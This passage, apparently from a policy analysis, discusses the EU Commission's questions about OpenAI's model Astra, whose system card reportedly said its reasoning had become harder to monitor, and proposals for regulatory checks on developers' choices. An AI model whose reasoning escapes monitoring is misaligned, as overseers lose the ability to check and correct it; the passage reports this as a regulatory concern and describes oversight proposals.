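Martino Lena also points out that OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released Astra anyway, relying mainly on the model's training to behave well. The Commission's November questions therefore covered a problem that OpenAI had already disclosed and accepted. More information from OpenAI might show how serious the problem is, but the Commission would still have to decide whether the release was acceptable.

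She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's development where such judgements arise, and that developers explain their choice at each one. The office could then compare companies and challenge unusual choices without setting a fixed standard for every test. This would cost much less than a full evaluation, but it would rely on developers to describe their choices honestly. Hungary has proposed a more direct check, placing EU safety teams inside the companies.
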